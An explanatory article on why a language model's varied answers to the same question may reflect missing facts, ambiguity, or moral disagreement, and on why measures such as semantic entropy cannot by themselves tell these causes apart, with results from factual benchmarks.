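# Telling factual uncertainty from moral disagreement in a language model's varied answers

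## What it can mean when a model answers the same question differently

A large language model, the kind of program that produces text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may give different answers when a user asks it the same question in several fresh conversations. Sometimes only the phrasing changes, but sometimes the model gives three dates for one event, or recommends a policy in one reply and opposes it in the next. In a procedure called repeated sampling, researchers ask a question many times and record how the answers vary. They often take a wide spread as a sign that the model is "unsure", which can mean several things. The model may lack a fact, it may have no settled view on a moral question, or its answers may reflect the views of different people who accept the same facts but care about different things.

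Three questions illustrate the difference. The first, *When is Adam Kalai's birthday?*, comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote with Nachum and other colleagues. It has a single correct answer, but an obscure one. The second is *Should the law allow a competent, terminally ill adult an assisted death?* Facts bear on this, such as how often doctors misjudge the time a patient has left, but two people who agree on every such fact can still give opposite answers. The third, *Should a city tax sugary drinks?*, is a mixed question, one that depends on both disputed facts and disputed values. People can disagree about how much less residents would drink, whether they would shop in the next town instead, and how much of the tax poor households would pay. They can also disagree about how far a government may steer adults for the sake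 of their own health.

### How a model produces an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the question and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the computation again. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 as the opening word of a reply on the drinks tax, and "No" has 0.4, then about 60 replies in 100 will open with "Yes". For a whole answer of n tokens, the steps multiply:

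P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each step depends on the ones before it, so a single early draw can set the position the reply takes. If the reply starts with "Yes", the rest will usually argue for the tax.

Two answers can be worded differently but mean the same thing, such as "15 June" and "June 15th". Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that share a meaning gives the model's predictive distribution, p, which is the probability of each distinct answer. Researchers usually estimate p by repeated sampling, and some then compute semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings spread. Small samples give rough estimates. If the true share of "Yes" is 60%, about one in six batches of ten replies will contain four or fewer "Yes" answers.

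Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's answers by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time, but often it isn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. Once the engineers made the order constant, all 1,000 replies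 were identical.

Queens is part of New York City, so the answers did not disagree about the facts where they first diverged. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, a tiny rounding difference near the start can grow into a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

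### Six causes of variation

The simplest reason a model's answers vary is that it doesn't know the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Their explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the distribution of language in a huge body of text. The model can learn from this text what a birthday looks like, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The paper uses this to derive a lower bound on false answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should be expected to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

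In other cases the user has left something out. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. If the model assumes a different country each time, its answers will vary even if it has every release date right. Such gaps are common. Min and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries.

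Some questions have several correct answers. A model asked several times to name a river in France may name the Loire, then the Rhône, then the Seine. The user left nothing out, so asking for clarification would be pointless.

Moral uncertainty can also make a model's answers vary. Training may leave a model with no stable way to weigh a dying patient's wish for relief against the danger that frail people will feel pressured to die. Its answer on assisted death may then depend on which token it happens to sample early in the response.

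The same split on the same question can also come from a mixture of many people's values. Campaigners, priests, nurses and philosophers have all written about assisted death, and a model that has learned from their writing may argue like one of them in one sample and like another in the next. This mixture is not a reliable measure of public opinion, though. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of US adults, using a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few "foundations" such as care, fairness and loyalty. Most models gave more weight than the public to the foundations that liberals stress and less to those that conservatives stress. Models from different companies also differed systematically, and larger and more capable models differed more from the public. The sample of questions and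 responses was small, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

It is hard to tell from a model's verdicts alone whether it has changed its moral viewpoint or is simply incoherent. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) therefore compares a model's replies only within one school of ethics at a time, such as utilitarianism. It turns the replies into logical statements and counts the contradictions. Switching between schools cannot explain a contradiction found within a single school.

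Last, a model may react to things that should make no difference, such as whether "allow" or "forbid" comes first in a list of options. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how easily changes to a story flip a moral verdict. It used 2,939 scenarios from "Am I the Asshole?", an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. To separate sampling noise from the effect of the alterations, the researchers first repeated the unaltered scenarios and scored the spread of verdicts from 0 (the same verdict every time) to 1 (verdicts spread evenly over the options). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, so both hardly varied. Yet no two of the four models tested agreed on more than 77.3% of the scenarios, so these two disagreed with each other on more than a fifth of them.

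### Uncertainty that knowledge would remove, and uncertainty that it would not

Statisticians sort uncertainty by whether more knowledge would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and training data that gave Kalai's birthday often enough would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself and would remain even if the model knew everything. Examples are the French rivers and the Harry Potter question as the user typed it. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which deals with medical questions, also uses "aleatoric" for uncertainty caused by vague user inputs.

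A common formula, which Kirchhof and colleagues quote from Depeweg and colleagues, divides the total into these two parts:

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y ; θ)

H is entropy, a measure of spread that equals zero when one answer is certain, and θ ranges over the candidate models that could explain the data. E[H(y | θ)] averages the spread that each candidate predicts and represents aleatoric uncertainty. I(y ; θ) measures how much the candidates' predictions differ and represents epistemic uncertainty. For example, a fair coin has known odds, so the one bit of uncertainty about the next toss is all aleatoric. If a trick coin has the same face on both sides and you don't know which face, there is also one bit of uncertainty about the next toss, but it is all epistemic, and looking at the coin removes it.

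The trick coin also shows why the definitions are contested. Under the formula, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the two remaining candidates completely contradict each other. Another school measures it by the number of candidates left, so with only two it is close to zero. Conversation makes the two kinds of uncertainty even harder to separate, because a chatbot can ask "In which country?" and remove variation that seemed to belong to the question. Kirchhof and colleagues cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the choice of label depends mainly on which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

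A model's split answers about assisted death are hard to classify as epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, because the choice depends on one's position in moral philosophy. The split looks epistemic if the question has a correct answer that better moral thinking would reveal, but more like aleatoric uncertainty if it involves a conflict that no knowledge would resolve.

### Moral uncertainty and value pluralism

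Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral view or verdict is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) isolate it from factual uncertainty by stipulating that all the facts are known. In one case, Alice can spend £20 on eating out or on four bed nets that will protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do either way, but she does not know whether she must give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. In another case, a government considering a carbon tax knows that the tax will make people now alive poorer and will, on balance, benefit people in the future, but it does not know how to weigh one group against the other. Similarly, the city's councillors could have a perfect forecast of how the drinks tax would affect sales, health and household budgets, and they may still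 not know how much interference a given gain in health can justify.

MacAskill and colleagues give three reasons why people should often be in this state. Ethics is difficult, and people easily miss their own biases. On many moral issues, equally intelligent and well-read people disagree after long reflection. People are also overconfident in general. In psychological studies, subjects who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time.

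In their framework, a person divides her credence, or degree of belief, among moral theories, such as 0.6 for a theory that permits assisted death and 0.4 for one that forbids it. Someone with those credences who was asked on ten days would say "probably yes" every time, rather than yes on six days and no on four, so a 60/40 split in a model's replies does not match how a person would express them. Her actions also need not follow the larger credence. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she takes the opposite view seriously too. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so she should order it. Jane would give that answer every time, so her answers would not reveal her doubt.

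Value pluralism, by contrast, is the view that several values are sound, that they can conflict, and that reasonable people may weigh them differently. In its classic statement, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) argues that liberty, equality, justice and public order are all genuine ends and that realising one can mean sacrificing another. He writes that he would give up some of his own freedom to avoid glaring inequality, but would not call the result more freedom, because "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". He also denies that all values can be measured on one scale, which would make moral decision something that "a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

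A pluralist can therefore be torn without being ignorant. A doctor may be certain that a patient's autonomy matters, that protecting frail patients matters, and that no law on assisted death fully serves both.

### How philosophers would read a split verdict

Suppose a model answers the assisted-death question 100 times and says yes in 60 replies and no in 40. A moral realist, who holds that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks, will say that either 40 or 60 of those replies are wrong. The best reason for this view is a short proof that Kölbel (2003) presents, and then resists, in *Faultless Disagreement*. A disagreement is faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake. But if the claim is true, the person who denies it believes something untrue, and if it is false, the person who asserts it does. So if believing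 something untrue is a mistake, no disagreement is faultless. On this reading, the split shows ignorance, though perhaps blameless ignorance. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that realism can allow for faultless moral disagreement as long as faultlessness is understood epistemically, as a matter of how well people formed their beliefs rather than whether the beliefs are true.

A pluralist may see the 60/40 split as fairly representing a conflict between goods. Berlin's best reason for pluralism is that in ordinary life we constantly face choices between ends that seem equally ultimate, and nothing we observe supports the hope that all good things can be reconciled. A realist can reply that conflicting goods may still have one best balance in each case, which nobody has found yet. The two disagree about whether that balance exists, but pluralism does not require giving up on moral truth.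 In a passage that the blog post *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007) reproduces, Berlin rejects the attitude that one person favours kindness, another prefers concentration camps, and there is no more to say. He holds that the values human beings can recognisably pursue are finite in number. So a pluralist who welcomes a split on assisted death can still call a split on torture for amusement a plain error. She would also find counts of yes and no unhelpful, since they do not show which goods are in conflict.

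For a relativist, the two verdicts can contradict each other without anyone having made a mistake. Kölbel reaches this position by changing one premise of the proof. On his version, a mistake is believing something that is not true from one's own perspective, and people can have different perspectives. His best reason is that we already treat disagreements differently depending on their subject. If two people count different numbers of heads in a room, at least one has miscounted, and they count again. If they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, neither looks for an error. A realist who grants that both people reasoned flawlessly has to explain how flawless reasoning led one of them to a false belief. Kölbel's own cases mostly concern taste, and he lists moral value only as a candidate, so applying his view to assisted death needs further argument.

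Relativism is also harder to apply to a language model than to a crowd. Kölbel's disputants are two thinkers, each with a perspective, whereas a hundred samples from one model come from a single system. If that system has one perspective, its conflicting answers are contradictions even by the relativist's standard. The claim that nobody errs becomes plausible only if the samples reproduce the outlooks of different people, as they might if the model had learned a mixture of values from text.

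Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements express attitudes instead of beliefs, so it is unclear what they can mean by being morally unsure. MacAskill and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for them. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* replies that ambivalence, which is having conflicting attitudes, can take the place of the degrees of certainty that other views use.

These positions call for different replies to the user. If the answers vary because of ignorance, the reply should express doubt. If they vary because goods conflict, it should explain what is lost under each verdict. If they vary because perspectives differ, it should state whose perspective each verdict expresses. Developers who write rules for how a model should handle contested questions are choosing among these positions, even if they don't mention metaethics.

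### Disagreement among people is not enough

Human disagreement about a question doesn't show that it is a question of values, because people often disagree about facts too. *Disagreements*, by Cohnitz and Marques, lists "what happens around them" first among the things people disagree about, before taste and values. If a survey asked strangers to guess Kalai's birthday, they would give dates throughout the year, even though the question doesn't involve values.

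Berlin distinguished disagreements about ends from disagreements about means. Where people agree on ends, he wrote, only technical questions remain, which experts or machines can settle. That is right in principle, but experts can take a long time to settle a technical question and may disagree loudly in the meantime. Two economists who both want healthier residents and lighter burdens on the poor can still disagree about a drinks tax because they predict different responses from shoppers. Better data could end their dispute. A disagreement is about values when the parties accept the same facts and still differ, for instance because one minds official interference more than the other does.

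The two can also occur in the same dispute. Kölbel describes Bob and Paul disagreeing about a matter of taste, which of two film stars was prettier, and points out that Bob may have forgotten what one of them looked like. If so, a photograph might end the argument. Similarly, some opponents of assisted death might change their minds if they learned that safeguards work better than they had feared, and some supporters might if they learned that safeguards work worse than they had thought. A count of supporters and opponents does not show how many would change their minds for such reasons.

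## Why the spread of answers cannot by itself show its cause

### How semantic entropy works

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy so that differences in phrasing would not count as uncertainty. In its example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of these three strings is 0.94. Merging the two answers that name Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

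Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method in the form that most later work uses. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues collected ten answers per question, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether one answer follows from another, given the question, and then whether the reverse holds. Two answers go into the same group only if each follows from the other. "She was born on 15 June" implies "She was born in June", but not the other way round, so these two stay apart.
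3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c), and compute the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c). If the developer does not reveal the model's probabilities, the share of answers that fall into each group can stand in for p(c).

The program can group answers wrongly. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the automatic judgements were right for 92.7% of them on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a model sometimes said that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service "in 1998" and sometimes "on 1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answers as uncertain. Long answers are even harder to group, because two essays in favour of assisted death will hardly ever imply each other sentence by sentence. Anyone who applies the method to such essays must first reduce each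 one to its verdict.

Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw would have produced a different answer. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed on the raw wording. Farquhar and colleagues did not design the method to catch errors that a model repeats every time, and they say their analysis does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

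Suppose now that a model answers two questions ten times each. One asks for the birthday of an obscure chemist, and five answers say 3 July while five say 15 June. The other asks whether the law should allow assisted death, and five answers say yes while five say no. Each question produces two groups with a share of 0.5, so for each the semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

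The results match because the computation uses only the sizes of the groups, not the content of the answers. Ignorance is the obvious explanation for the two dates, but it is only one of several possible explanations for the answers on assisted death, and the result of 0.69 gives no reason to prefer any of them.

### When a question has one right answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, worked out the conditions under which such a number does reveal ignorance. They compare the model's predictive distribution, p, with a reference distribution, p*, which is the distribution of answers against which they judge the model. For a birthday, p* gives the true date a probability of 1. For "Name a river in France", it spreads over many rivers. Their measure of total uncertainty is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p(y) when the answers y come from p*. It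 splits exactly into two parts:

−Σ p*(y) ln p(y) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*) is the entropy of the reference distribution p*. It does not depend on the model, and Tomov and colleagues call it aleatoric uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y)/p(y)], is zero when the model's distribution p matches p*, and grows when the model gives little probability to answers that are common in p*. They call this epistemic uncertainty because they assume a good enough model could match p*.

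A model that gives the same false date every time has a very large KL, or error, although nothing in its answers looks uncertain. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for often failing to distinguish a model's uncertainty from its performance. In their account, uncertainty depends only on the model's own predictions, while performance depends on how those predictions compare with something outside the model.

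If a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the error reduces to −ln p(right answer). High entropy then implies error, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot put much on any one answer, including the right one. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.5 or more means that neither has a probability above about 0.8. Even if the more probable answer is right, the error is at least −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At the maximum entropy of 0.69, the error is also 0.69, whichever answer is right.

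Low entropy usually indicates that a model knows the answer, but the argument for this is statistical. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.99 on 80% of questions. When that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.01, so the log loss is at least −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If the average log loss over all questions is only 0.3, such mistakes can occur on at most 0.3 ÷ 4.6, or 6.5%, of all questions, which is about 8% of the confident ones. So at least about 92% of the model's confident answers must be right.

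This guarantee applies to a collection of questions, not to any single one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics question to which a small model's sampled answers agreed with each other but were wrong.

### Why no formula applied to p can separate the causes

Once a question may have more than one acceptable answer, both arguments fail. Tomov and colleagues prove that the fault does not lie with entropy in particular. Suppose there are K possible answers, and let f be any function that takes p and returns a number. It could be the entropy, the share of the commonest answer, or a formula that nobody has invented yet. Now take any p and consider two possible situations:

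- The reference distribution is the same as the model's, p* = p. Then KL(p*‖p) = 0, and the model has made no error.
- Only one answer is right, and it is the one to which the model gives its lowest probability, p_min. Then KL(p*‖p) = −ln p_min. Since K probabilities add up to 1, the lowest of them is at most 1/K, so the error is at least ln K.

The model's answers have the same distribution in both situations, so f returns the same number, although the error is zero in one and large in the other. Taking more samples does not help, because it only improves the estimate of p, and the proof already assumes that p is known exactly.

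The 5–5 splits illustrate this. With p = (0.5, 0.5), the error is 0.69 if p* = (1, 0), as it is for the chemist's birthday if 3 July is right. If p* = (0.5, 0.5), the error is zero, and the entropy is 0.69 either way. A model can also look sure when it should not. If p = (0.99, 0.01) and p* = (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is only 0.06, but the error is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

Measured against an even reference distribution, the model that looks undecided has no error, while the one that looks sure has a large error. Tomov and colleagues point out that ambiguity would not be a problem if its extent were known. If every question were known to have an even spread of correct answers, low entropy, rather than high entropy, would be the warning sign. In practice, questions differ in how widely their good answers should be spread, and the right spread for a given question is unknown.

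Experiments on factual questions agree with the theory. Tomov and colleagues found that standard methods did little better than chance on questions with several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that several valid answers raise the usual uncertainty scores, while a vague question lowers them.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% while being very unsure of that figure for lack of data. The probability alone does not show how sure she is of it.

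### Why several models do not solve the problem

Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by asking several models, called an ensemble, the same question and measuring how much they disagree. The usual measure is mutual information, the term I(y; θ) in the formula that Kirchhof and colleagues quote. It equals the entropy of the models' averaged distribution minus the average entropy of their individual distributions.

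If there is one right answer, mutual information works for the same reason entropy does. It can't exceed the entropy of the averaged distribution, so a high value means the average is widely spread and must give the right answer too little probability.

Mutual information also fails to measure error when a question has more than one acceptable answer. Suppose that one model always says yes to assisted death and another always says no. Each has an entropy of zero and their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the mutual information is 0.69, the maximum for two answers. If the reference distribution p* is also (0.5, 0.5), the average has no error. Two models that each insist on a different birthday for the chemist also score 0.69, but their average does have error because only one birthday can be correct. Agreement between models doesn't show that their error is low, either. If both models say yes to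 assisted death 99% of the time, their mutual information is zero, but their error against an even reference distribution is 1.61.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, finds another weakness in ensembles. Young proves that in one common kind of training, the models converge on the same prediction, so their disagreement vanishes even though the underlying uncertainty remains. In another kind, their disagreement is left over from the random numbers training started with, and its size depends on a setting the engineers chose.

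### What to compare a moral answer with

Calculating a model's error on the assisted-death question requires deciding what p* is. A register of births settles this for a birthday, but a moral question has at least three candidates for p*, and each leads to a different diagnosis of the same answers. The table compares a model that says yes in half its replies with one that says yes in 99% of them.

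| Reference for the assisted-death question | Error if the model says yes 50% of the time | Error if it says yes 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is the one right verdict | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| "No" is the one right verdict | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| Opinion is split 50/50 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Opinion is 70% yes, 30% no | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Both verdicts are defensible | 0 | 0 |

A moral realist holds that a single verdict is right. The 50/50 model is then in error whichever verdict that is, while the steady model is either nearly perfect or very wrong. With factual questions, low entropy was reassuring because checking the model's answers against the right ones had shown that its average error was small. There is no agreed list of right answers to moral questions, so a realist who sees a model give the same verdict 99 times in 100 can't tell whether it has found the moral truth or only learned one side's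 view very thoroughly.

Researchers who compare models with people generally use the shares of human opinion as p*. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) judges models by how well they reproduce the spread of human judgements on real dilemmas. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) models disagreement among the people who labelled moral texts, and classes it as aleatoric uncertainty. This choice makes sense if the aim is distributional pluralism, which means that a model's answers, over many samples, should match the shares of views in a population. But the measured error then depends on which population one chooses. The 50/50 model has no error when compared with an evenly divided country, but the same answers have some error when compared with a country where 70% support assisted death. Classing all human disagreement as aleatoric also ignores the part that rests on disputed facts.

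The more serious objection is that a popular view can be wrong. In a society where 90% of people approved of slavery, a model that endorsed slavery in 90% of its replies would have an error of zero by this measure, while a model that condemned it in 99% of its replies would have an error of 3.82.

Even on factual questions, how often an answer appears in text is a poor measure of whether it is correct. Tomov and colleagues estimate the reference distribution, p*, by counting how often Wikipedia states each correct answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they count 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so p* is about (0.67, 0.33). A model that answers "Anna" 99% of the time is correct each time it does, but its error against p* is about 2.5. They argue that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training text, so the reference should come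 from such text. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this limit. Even if they do, the frequencies reflect what people write about most. This may be harmless for film characters, but not for medicines for type 2 diabetes, another of their examples, where the right choice depends on the patient. On assisted death, a reference built this way would give the most weight to whoever had published the most. Bickford Smith and colleagues note more generally that a reference distribution can be imperfect, so people who design tests around one must interpret the results carefully.

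A pluralist might prefer a set of defensible answers without assigning a share to each. If S is that set, a natural measure of error is −ln p(S), where p(S) is the total probability the model gives to the answers in S. This equals the smallest KL that any reference distribution confined to S could give, and if S has only one member, the measure reduces to the earlier formula for a single right answer. By this measure, a model that always says "the Loire" when asked for a French river has no error, which seems right. On assisted death, if both verdicts are in the set, neither model in the table has any error, and the entropy of their answers has no bearing on how good those answers are.

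This option requires somebody to decide which answers belong in the set, which is itself a moral judgement. Most people would include both verdicts on assisted death and only one on torture for amusement, but many cases fall in between. The measure also gives a perfect score to a model that always says yes to a contested question and never mentions that thoughtful people say no, so its users would never find out about the disagreement. Overton pluralism, the aim that one answer should set out the range of reasonable views, is meant to prevent this, but checking for it requires reading whole answers.

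These calculations assume that every reply is a yes or a no. A model may instead give the case for each verdict in every reply and decline to choose. Those replies would all fall into one group with a semantic entropy of zero, the same as for a model that says yes every time without giving a reason. Semantic entropy measures only how much the replies vary in meaning, so it does not detect doubt that every reply expresses in the same way.

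### The two labels conflict as well

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that researchers define "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in contradictory ways, so leaving p* for later would not let them start from agreed terms. They list seven schools of thought. For the trick coin, one school puts epistemic uncertainty at its maximum and another puts it close to zero. A third measures epistemic uncertainty by how far a question lies from the training data, so its estimate for the coin would depend on how much similar data the model had seen.

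Aleatoric uncertainty has the same problem. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error will remain however much data she collects, so one school calls that error aleatoric. Another says it isn't aleatoric, because she could remove it by fitting a curve. Even when researchers agree on one formula, its estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may carry much the same information. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues on image classifiers, in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

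Papers differ on whether semantic entropy measures epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues present it as a detector of errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which sounds epistemic, while *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) describes it as a measure of "aleatoric semantic uncertainty". A developer who relied on these labels would draw opposite conclusions from the same score, depending on which paper they followed.

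Young later proved one of these contradictions as a theorem, using a case in which mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, disagrees completely with the textbook definition. All the training data come from one setting, where outcomes are fair coin tosses, but the question concerns another setting, where a hidden switch fixes the outcome. The coin tosses carry no information about the switch, so the mutual information stays at ln 2 however many of them the model is trained on. All the uncertainty is therefore epistemic according to the measure, but none of it is under the definition, because more of the same data would never remove it. One observation from the other setting would remove it.

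Young therefore replaces the two categories with three, splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only a different source would remove. Uncertainty about the chemist's birthday could be of either kind. If some documents of the kind used in training mention the date, training on more of them will help. If none do, the model could learn it only from another source, such as the register of births.

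Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are useful during training, for example when engineers decide which data to collect next, as long as whoever uses the terms defines them precisely. For a chatbot's users, the two categories would be too coarse even if everyone agreed on them. Vague questions, questions with many correct answers and conflicts between values could all count as aleatoric, but each calls for a different reply.

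### What the proof leaves open

The proof applies to methods that use only p, and it allows any p*, but the question itself usually gives more information. A question about a birthday has one right answer, so once a system recognises that kind of question, high entropy is again a sign of error. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) first predicts whether a question is ambiguous, then uses that prediction to estimate whether the model's answer is wrong. This approach suits questions about birthdays and rivers better than moral questions, because people disagree about how many right answers a moral question has. The drinks tax question would be harder still, since a system would have to separate the forecasts from the values before classifying either.

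The answers can also include reasons for their verdicts. In the 5–5 splits, the replies on the chemist's birthday might give no support for either date, while those on assisted death might appeal to a patient's autonomy on one side and to pressure on frail people on the other. Semantic entropy does not capture this difference if it groups replies by verdict alone. The reasons are useful evidence, but they do not prove what caused the split, because a model can write a plausible justification for a verdict it reached by chance.

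Another approach is to have the model describe the spread itself. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) prompts a model to state a whole distribution in each reply, such as an 80% chance of sun, 15% of cloud and 5% of rain, and then compares the distributions across replies. This could distinguish the two 5–5 splits. Suppose five replies give 3 July a probability of 100% and five give 15 June 100%. All 0.69 of the entropy then comes from differences between replies. On assisted death, suppose all ten replies describe informed people as about evenly divided. The 0.69 is then within each reply, because all ten give the same distribution. The method depends on the model reporting these numbers honestly and accurately, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to be overconfident. A model could also be right that people are divided and still have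 no settled view about who is correct.

A researcher might also tell the model to assume that doctors predict survival accurately and that safeguards work, and then ask about assisted death again. If the split disappears, it probably depended on those facts. If it persists, values become a likelier explanation, although the model may just be incoherent. Surveys of people could similarly record what respondents believe about the facts along with their verdicts, which would give a better reference than a count of supporters and opponents alone.

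The proof also does not cover methods that look inside the model. Computing p from the model's internal activations loses information, so Liang and colleagues rank the activations above the answers as a source of evidence about uncertainty. Experiments must show whether the activations of today's models contain the needed information. The probes that Tomov and colleagues trained on activations also did poorly on ambiguous questions.

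Tomov and colleagues tested only methods for extracting uncertainty from a model already trained for something else. They put most hope in training models to represent uncertainty from the start, for instance by teaching a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question.

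## Tests on factual questions with one or several right answers

To test their proof on real models, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a reference distribution, p*, for each question. They adapted two existing collections. MAQA's questions have several correct answers even when carefully worded, and AmbigQA contains Google queries, many of them ambiguous. The versions with reference distributions, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

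### How the experiment measured error

Tomov and colleagues estimated each reference distribution in four steps:

1. A language model reworded the question to ask for a single answer. For example, it changed a question about the components of the fire triangle to "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
2. A program searched about 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both a keyword from the question and one of the correct answers.
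3. Another language model read these passages and kept only the ones that state the fact. A passage calling Steve Jobs the chief executive of Apple does not count as evidence that he founded it.
4. Each answer's share of the remaining passages became its probability in p*. For the fire triangle there were 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so p* is about (0.35, 0.36, 0.29).

The researchers tested three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Each comes in a base version, which has had only pretraining, and an instruct version, which has also been trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. To estimate p, they sampled 30 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took KL(p*‖p) as the model's true error.

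They then checked whether each method gave higher uncertainty scores to the questions with larger errors. They measured this with concordance, the chance that the question with the higher uncertainty score in a pair also has the larger error. A perfect method would score 1 and random guessing 0.5. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with one right answer each.

The table gives the range of scores across the six models. A probe is a small program that predicts a model's error from its internal activations, read here just before the model answers. The ensemble score is the mutual information between the three models' answers, computed once for the base versions and once for the instruct versions. Iterative prompting tests whether a suggestion changes the model's answer.

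| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did much worse once questions had several right answers. The ensemble's score fell the most, from 0.85 or more on TriviaQA to chance on MAQA*. Scores on AmbigQA* were mostly a little higher than on MAQA*, probably because many AmbigQA* questions have one answer that makes up most of the count, so they are more like quiz questions. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods did worse than chance at ranking errors.

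Activations may still contain information about the source of uncertainty, despite the probes' poor results. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Ahdritz and colleagues in which small probes could distinguish questions that nobody can answer from questions that a larger model can answer. That task is easier than estimating how far a model's answers are from a reference distribution.

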